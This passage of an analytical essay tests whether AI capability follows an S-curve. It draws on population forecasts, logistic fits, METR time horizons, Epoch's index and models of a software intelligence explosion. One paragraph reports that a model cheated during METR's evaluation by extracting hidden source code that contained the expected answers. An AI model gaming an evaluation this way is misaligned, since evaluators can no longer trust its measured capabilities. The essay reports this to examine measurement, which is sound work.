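The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year. As Cohen told Popular Science, von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." But the population stayed above the formula's curve for another three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to fail around 1993, and in the figures behind the table, the population drops below the curve at about that time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still put the population above the curve in 1994. In 1990, the formula's total was within 5 percent of the actual population, although growth had been slowing for more than 25 years.

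Until then the formula was more accurate than professional forecasts. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) cites the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Marchetti and colleagues give the example of a 1951 United Nations forecast of between 2.98 and 3.64 billion people in 1980. The actual number was 4.45 billion, and the formula gives 4.0 billion.

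### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues only sketched why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer worked out a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The simplest form of his model has two parts.

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. If A is the level of technology, its percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to population: (1/A)·dA/dt = g·N.
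2. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Total output is A·N^α, with α between 0 and 1. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it falls back. Output per person, A·N^(α−1), therefore stays constant, which means that N grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A.

Together these give

(1/N)·dN/dt = g·N/(1 − α),

which is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

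Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with the most people should have advanced furthest. By 1500 there were about 5 people per square kilometer in Europe, Asia and Africa combined, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This order fits the prediction, but with so few regions, other differences, such as which animals people could domesticate, could explain it.

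### The link that broke

*1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) describes the mechanism as a loop in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people. Ideas continued to raise output, but the second half of the loop failed because families used the gains to become richer instead of larger. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than 2.3 today, by United Nations estimates.

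Explanations for the change vary. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), medicine, hygiene and better food usually allow more children to survive, and parents then have fewer, helped by contraception and city life. Modis credits rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than raise children. He notes that only China, with about a fifth of the world's population, imposed birth limits nationwide by law. Marchetti and colleagues doubt that falling mortality is the whole cause, because families limited births long before 1800. They could not find a rule that predicts fertility. In Sweden, it fell from 2.5 children per woman in 1964 to 1.6 in 1977, rose to 2.0 by 1992, and has since fallen to about 1.4.

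The hyperbola would have failed soon in any case. Alexander points out that people can reproduce only so fast, however much food they have, which limits a population's growth rate rather than its size. The Hutterites, a North American religious community that rejected birth control, grew by about 4 percent a year in the first half of the twentieth century. From 2002 onward, the formula requires the whole world's population to grow faster than that.

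### Slowing without a ceiling

The S-curve objection assumes that growth slows because the quantity that is growing is approaching a limit, but population growth slowed without any sign that the Earth was running out of room or food. The food supply per person has risen by roughly a third since the early 1960s, and fertility fell early in the richest countries, where resources were least scarce.

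This partly helps the objector. A runaway trend can end well before it reaches physical limits, so Kurzweil cannot defend his forecast just by showing how much computation those limits allow. But it also undermines the usual way of estimating a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the amount of slowing shows how close the quantity is to its ceiling. If growth slows because people want something different, the slowing doesn't show this, and growth can turn negative. A logistic curve never declines, but the current United Nations projection, as reported in Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), has world population peaking near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and declining to about 10.2 billion by 2100.

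Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did not allow for this, but the article did, recommending a "peoplo-stat" to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says that the doomsday was tongue-in-cheek and the larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves. But von Foerster and his colleagues seriously defended their mathematics when demographers attacked it, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without the special taxes and laws that they had listed as options.

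### Logistic fits to population and GDP

Forecasters began fitting logistic curves to human populations long before the growth rate peaked. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted one to the United States and got a ceiling of 197 million, which the population passed in the late 1960s. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that such fits usually work for a while and then stop matching the data, so they fitted two or more successive logistics to each country, reasoning that new technology raises the limit. Modis fitted one logistic, on top of a constant base, to world population from 1900 to 2009.

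| Population | Data to | Fitted ceiling | Outcome or current projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1975 | 53 million | 56.5 million at the 2021 census |
| Japan | 1992 | 136 million | Peaked at about 128 million around 2010, now falling |
| United States | 1993 | About 390 million, around 2100 | 366 million in 2100 (US Census Bureau) |
| World (Modis) | 2009 | About 9 billion | Peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (United Nations) |

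The errors are modest, partly because most of the growth had already happened when forecasters fitted the curves. England's population passed its fitted ceiling with the help of immigration, while Japan's began to shrink before reaching its own. Marchetti and colleagues called their American estimate "acrobatic" because other combinations of curves fitted equally well. The late 2030s will provide a clear test of the world fit, when the United Nations expects the population to pass 9 billion.

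Modis's other fit, to data since the time of Christ, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times the 9 billion ceiling. The two fits differ because no logistic curve that starts near zero can describe the whole record. The percentage growth rate on such a curve falls from the beginning, whereas the population's growth rate rose for centuries and then fell. Modis suggests that further S-curves might follow the present one, and cites a calculation by Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If Marchetti is right, resources do not set the 9 billion limit.

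Modis also expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, the approximate midpoint of his logistic fit to GDP. Because a logistic curve is symmetric, output should rise by as many dollars in the decade after the midpoint as in the decade before it. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, output in 2017 dollars rose by about $2.9 trillion from 2003 to 2013 and $4.9 trillion from 2013 to 2023. Average annual growth rose from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. The first decade included the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the second look better, but the progressive slowdown has not appeared.

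A steady exponential doesn't fit the longer record either. American output grew by about 3.5 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century and has grown by about 2 percent a year since 2000. A drop to a lower steady rate could explain why Modis's logistic fitted better than his exponential.

### Whether machines could restart the loop

In the series that Alexander uses, the doubling time of world output also shortened over thousands of years, then stopped shortening around 1960. He attributes the change to population. Tractors could replace people in farm work but not in inventing, so a richer world no longer automatically had proportionally more inventors.

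AI could change this if it can do research, because money could then buy researchers directly. Suppose the number of machine researchers is proportional to output, Y, and the percentage growth rate of output is proportional to the number of researchers. Then

dY/dt = c·Y²,

where c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth again, without anyone having more children. The result depends on ideas not becoming harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra researchers, which is the central question in models of AI research. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually, but thinks things could get very strange first.

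Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of estimated world output as three successive periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth rate was on the order of a hundred times the previous one. If the pattern continued, a fourth period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. Hanson considered this weak evidence because it rests on only two transitions.

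In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. The median date at which his model reaches infinity is 2047, close to Kurzweil's 2045, although Kurzweil used different data and chose his date by a different rule. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that economic growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and noted that a model with limited natural resources can explode and then collapse. Growth in recent decades was also slower than one would expect from his model.

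In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that economic growth had begun to accelerate. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily machines can replace other inputs, especially human labor. If they replace labor easily, firms use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent and growth accelerates. If they don't, the work that still needs people limits growth. Most of his tests were negative. For example, productivity growth had not sped up. Capital's share of income had risen, as the model requires, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away. His data predate ChatGPT, so they come from an economy in which machines did very little research.

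### How much ancient data can show

The long-run fits depend on figures for periods when hardly anyone counted people and nobody measured output. For the time of Christ, von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people, Modis estimates about 150 million, and a 1999 United Nations series gives 300 million. In that series the population grows only from 300 to 310 million over the next thousand years, while the formula's figure nearly doubles. The typical error of 7 percent therefore shows only how well the formula matched the estimates that von Foerster and his colleagues had found by 1960.

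The figures for ancient output are even weaker. Hanson used a series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, who estimated early incomes partly from population growth, following Kremer's theory. Any agreement between the series and the theory therefore comes partly from DeLong's method.

Supporters say that extrapolating the trend centuries ago would have given a similar date. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Alexander writes that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have arrived at the early twenty-first century. But by Birchenall's calculation, as Nautilus reports it, someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BC would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Alexander warns that his argument relies on judging heavily transformed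 graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. His chart of income per person leaves out every period in which incomes fell.

In 2020 the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data do not clearly show growth speeding up between the early farming era and the Industrial Revolution, and are also compatible with thousands of years of slow growth followed by one large jump. If so, population growth and new ideas may never have steadily reinforced each other, and there may be no such loop for AI to restart. AI could still cause another jump, but the argument for one would have to rest on how AI research works, because a single earlier jump is weak evidence of when the next will come or how large it will be.

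## Measurements of AI capability, 2019 to 2026

Test results measure AI systems directly, unlike figures for population and output. Since 2019, the length of programming task that the best system can complete in half of its attempts has grown from seconds to many hours. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth might already be in the upper half of an S-curve.

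### Scores that stop at 100 percent

Most benchmarks, which are tests of AI systems, report the percentage of questions answered correctly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives three examples of scores that rose within about a year. The best score rose from about 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and from about 10 to 25 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from about 75 to 85 percent.

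No score can pass 100 percent, so a benchmark's results have to flatten if systems keep improving. Suppose that the chance of completing a task is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Let β be 1, let every task on the benchmark take an hour, and let h double every seven months. The score then goes from 1 to 9, 50, 91 and 99 percent at intervals of 23 months. This is an exact logistic curve, although h grows exponentially throughout and has no ceiling.

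A score that flattens near 100 percent is therefore no evidence that AI progress is slowing, because no score can exceed 100 percent. A plateau well below that would be stronger evidence of a slowdown, if the questions that models still missed were valid. The logarithm that Fisher and Pry used for market shares, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns a logistic S-curve into a straight line. On that scale, the gain from 75 to 85 percent on GPQA Diamond is more than half as large as the gain from 10 to 25 percent on FrontierMath.

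Scores also depend on the software that connects a system to the test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a specialized software layer and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard one. Only the first score leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

### A measure in hours

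METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one, the 50 percent time horizon.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks several times each.
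3. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's chance of success as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

The logistic curve in step 3 describes one system's results at one moment, so it is not evidence about growth over time. The horizon is measured by how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks the systems complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% for each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

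In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated many of the horizons. The table also includes two later results. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the larger set. METR corrected a modeling mistake in March 2026, after publishing the January values.

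| System | Released | Horizon, 170 tasks | Horizon, 228 tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 173 min | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |
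| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Since 2019 the time horizon has doubled about every 196 days. Growth has been faster recently, but the measured rate depends on the tasks. For systems released since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old task set and 89 days on the new one. Poleg cites METR's fit to a later file with 26 systems, which gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

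METR fits an exponential curve because linear and hyperbolic curves fit the data up to March 2025 much worse. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### An S-curve through the same data

METR had reported that fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons puts the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputed this. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

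The logistic curve's ceiling is drawn on a chart without a value, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. That point fell in early June 2025, when the time horizon was about 100 minutes, between o3's 94 minutes in April and the 109 minutes of xAI's Grok 4 in July. The ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured errors. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve gives every system twice its measured horizon, GPT-4 adds 5.4², or 29, to the sum of squared errors, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the newest system, adds 173², or about 30,000, which is about a thousand times as much.

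The five systems released in 2025 largely determine the fit. Their horizons lie fairly close to a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve. Errors on the early systems barely affect the fit. A logistic curve with the same ceiling and inflection, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 6 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes. That fifty-fold error affects the fit no more than a 3 percent error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

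From o3 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, however, the horizon on the old tasks grew slightly more slowly than the long-run trend, at a rate that would double it in about eight months.

### What the next systems showed

On 19 December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, which was already above the ceiling seven weeks before the preprint's date of 9 February 2026. That estimate alone is weak evidence that the model had passed the ceiling, because the lower bound of its confidence interval on the old tasks is 110 minutes.

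METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint. Its horizon of about 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview's is at least nearly five times the ceiling. These estimates come from the new set of tasks, which had raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about 310 minutes, still just below the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6, 318 minutes.

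Astral Codex Ten lists the preprint first among S-curve forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The third entry is the United Nations' projections that falling birth rates were about to level off.

People who extrapolated the exponential were also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, after seeing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

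The new results rule out a ceiling of about three hours, and therefore an inflection point at 100 minutes, but they don't rule out a higher ceiling. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a horizon of 16 hours is 1.6 percent of the ceiling, and the growth rate has fallen by only 1.6 percent from its initial value. No data on AI systems are precise enough to detect a slowdown that small.

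### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, which the new results do not refute so clearly. It divides a system's ability into two parts. The base is what a language model learns from its initial training on large amounts of data. Reasoning is the ability to work through a problem step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon is

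h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r),

where b is the base ability, r is the reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both abilities follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for systems without reasoning. Fitted to METR's task results, the model puts the inflection point for the base at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models had begun to level off just as reasoning took over, and the two together looked like one exponential.

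A theorem supports the idea that S-curves can combine in this way. Take k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Well before the first inflection, f grows like e^(kx). Its relative growth rate is roughly the number of curves that have not yet flattened, so with three curves it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. After the last inflection, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

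In the theorem, percentage growth can only slow, whereas METR's measurements show it speeding up after 2023. Growth can speed up in the fitted model because 1 + γ₂·r stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to work. But both versions plateau because they assume a fixed number of components. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress will level off in their model unless there are further breakthroughs. This is the same disagreement as the one over successive technologies, where an S-curve for each component does not show whether another will follow.

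They compared the curves by calculating the mean squared error of each in minutes. The last column is the square root of that figure, which gives a typical error.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 min |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Two components, flexible curves | 512 | 23 min |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 min |

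The simple logistic scores best on the measure it was fitted to minimize, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm. The last row is also misleading. With γ₂ close to zero, the two exponential components reduce to a single exponential like METR's, which has less than an eighth of the error. So the poor result must come partly from how the model was fitted, not just from its shape.

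Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the curves come from different fitting methods. They also tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their models have more constants than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

### When the tasks ran out

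The two-component model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps rising while the model levels off. By then, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best systems.

The model's ceiling can still be roughly estimated, at perhaps 12 or 13 hours. A trend that doubles every 196 days fits both GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes, and reaches about six hours in June 2026. In the model, reasoning is then at half its ceiling and the base is well past its inflection, so the horizon could do little more than double. By METR's central estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had reached or passed the estimated ceiling months before June 2026. But the low ends of their ranges, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, are well below it, so these results count against the model without refuting it.

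The ranges are wide because the method needs tasks that a system fails, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR has measured human times for only five; the other times are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but in practice the length of the longest tasks limits what can be measured. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact; the same uncertainty would also hide a slowdown.

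Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same basic setup. For example, the system extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In September, METR (2026) relied on five long, difficult tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5.

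On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

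This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. However, the exponential would have grown by only about 60 percent between July and November, so the two curves had little time to separate.

### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal

Even with enough long tasks, a bend in the time-horizon trend could come from the scale used to measure it. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a statistical method behind many standardized tests, to estimate the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each AI system. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, requiring only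 that average difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

Difficulty rises steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check their method, they fitted it to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. It had a better average score than the best version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it did better on systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

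They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled, instead of its horizon, the points almost coincided with METR's (R² = 0.996). So the flat stretch doesn't explain the trend, though it makes the horizons within it hard to interpret.

METR's method may not extend easily beyond its longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply among longer tasks, the time horizon it measures could level off like an S-curve even while AI systems keep improving at the same pace. If difficulty hardly rises, the horizon could increase sharply without much real progress.

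### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score for each system, without relying on how long tasks take humans. Harder benchmarks can still distinguish between systems that score near 100 percent on easier ones, so the index has no fixed maximum. The disadvantage is that a point has no meaning outside the index.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time. By that rule, 14 points a year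 means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. A steady rise in the index therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, as long as the rule still applies to the newest systems.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

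The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in public systems alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth, but he thinks the unreleased systems rule that out. Naam notes that part of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors. None of these readings involves a slowdown, but a single jump would be a weak basis for extrapolating a faster rate.

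### Tests and real work

Critics of the time horizon also question what it measures. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work involves other people, unclear goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. METR acknowledges similar limits. It compares the times its human testers take to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

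The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success less well outside programming. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found a low correlation, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data and the index give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is also large at a 50 percent success rate, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

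A gap like this lowers the curve but does not necessarily change its growth rate. A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmarks by less than two years if it followed the same trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early by a growing margin. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If the new tasks were harder, the figures would understate the progress.

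## Whether the objection applies to self-improving AI

The S-curve objection applies to anyone who extends a trend, such as the time horizon or Epoch's index. The argument for an intelligence explosion starts instead from a mechanism, in which AI systems improve AI systems. That argument could hold even if every technology so far had followed an S-curve to its ceiling.

### An argument without a trend

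The computer scientist Ed Felten quotes I. J. Good's 1965 version of the argument in the CITP Blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises in *The Singularity* (2010): people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, improving on the same methods will produce AI more intelligent than any person, and repeating that step will produce AI as far above people as people are above mice. The repetition depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

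Neither version mentions a growth curve. In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Vernor Vinge defined the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. He considered the critical question to be how much computing power and software this would take, and whether progress would reach that level.

A flattening trend in human-made technology therefore doesn't refute the argument. If chips stopped improving in 2030, AI systems that can do research could still look for better algorithms to run on the existing chips. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 of the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

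### Loops with diminishing returns

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because every machine could design a better one and the gains could still add up to little. If the first redesign adds 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the improvements never end, but the total gain never exceeds 22 percent. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the condition for acceleration: each doubling must take less time than the one before, even though it is twice as large.

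François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science, for example, produces tools and knowledge that help scientists make further discoveries. But he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear despite exponential growth in the number of scientists, because problems get harder and large communities are difficult to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that science has not improved scientists' brains, which are one of the most important parts of the feedback loop.

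Yudkowsky's reply weakens the historical evidence against an explosion, but it doesn't show that better researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of research. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured could affect machine researchers too.

Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and of almost nothing that grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano cited the history of world population as a counterexample. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

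Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a "slowdown hypothesis" in the same volume as Modis's chapter. They accepted that human-like AI is possible but thought that the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed to slowing progress. The record since 2012 is different, and AI systems now complete programming tasks that take people many hours. They may still be right that each step is harder than the last, which is also Chollet's main point.

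### The loop as an equation

Economists have a standard equation for research that can turn this dispute into a question about two numbers. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, measured so that doubling S allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers. If L is the number of researchers, software improves at the rate

dS/dt = c·L^λ·S^(1−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to parallel effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

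Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to S. Adding a ceiling M in the same way as in the logistic equation gives

dS/dt = k·S^(1+λ−β)·(1 − S/M),

where k is another constant.

If λ equals β, this is the logistic equation. Modis's curve therefore describes the loop only if the returns to parallel effort exactly balance the rising difficulty of ideas, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

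The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises at first. Without a ceiling, growth would be hyperbolic, which supplies the theoretical basis that Felten found missing. With a ceiling, the percentage growth rate peaks when S reaches (λ−β)/(1+λ−β) of M. The inflection point comes later, at (1+λ−β)/(2+λ−β) of M, which is more than half of M.

In all four examples in the table, S starts at 1 and initially doubles in a year, λ is 0.6, and the ceiling is a million.

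| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 (logistic) | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Years to reach 10 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Years to reach 1,000 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Years to reach half the ceiling | 66 | 20 | 11 | 4.7 |
| Years to reach 99 percent of the ceiling | 117 | 27 | 13 | 4.9 |
| Highest percentage growth rate, compared with the start | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 31 |
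| Inflection point, share of the ceiling | 46% | 50% | 52% | 57% |

All four curves flatten at the same ceiling, and the first tenfold improvement takes a similar time in each. But the time to reach half the ceiling ranges from under 5 years to 66 years. When r is 2, software takes more than four years to become 1,000 times as efficient, and then improves another 500-fold in about six and a half months.

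A declining percentage growth rate, the usual warning sign of a ceiling, is also absent at first when r is above 1. When r is 1.2, the rate keeps rising until software reaches 9 percent of its ceiling.

The point at which progress stops accelerating also depends on how the limit takes effect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that r itself falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. An r of 1.2 then drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With the same millionfold ceiling, progress would stop accelerating after a tenfold improvement instead of a 90,000-fold one.

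### Estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r using data from the period when people did the research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several areas of AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an r above 1. Such estimates draw partly on Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's study of computer vision, which found that the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved about every nine months. The 95 percent range for that figure is 4 to 25 months.

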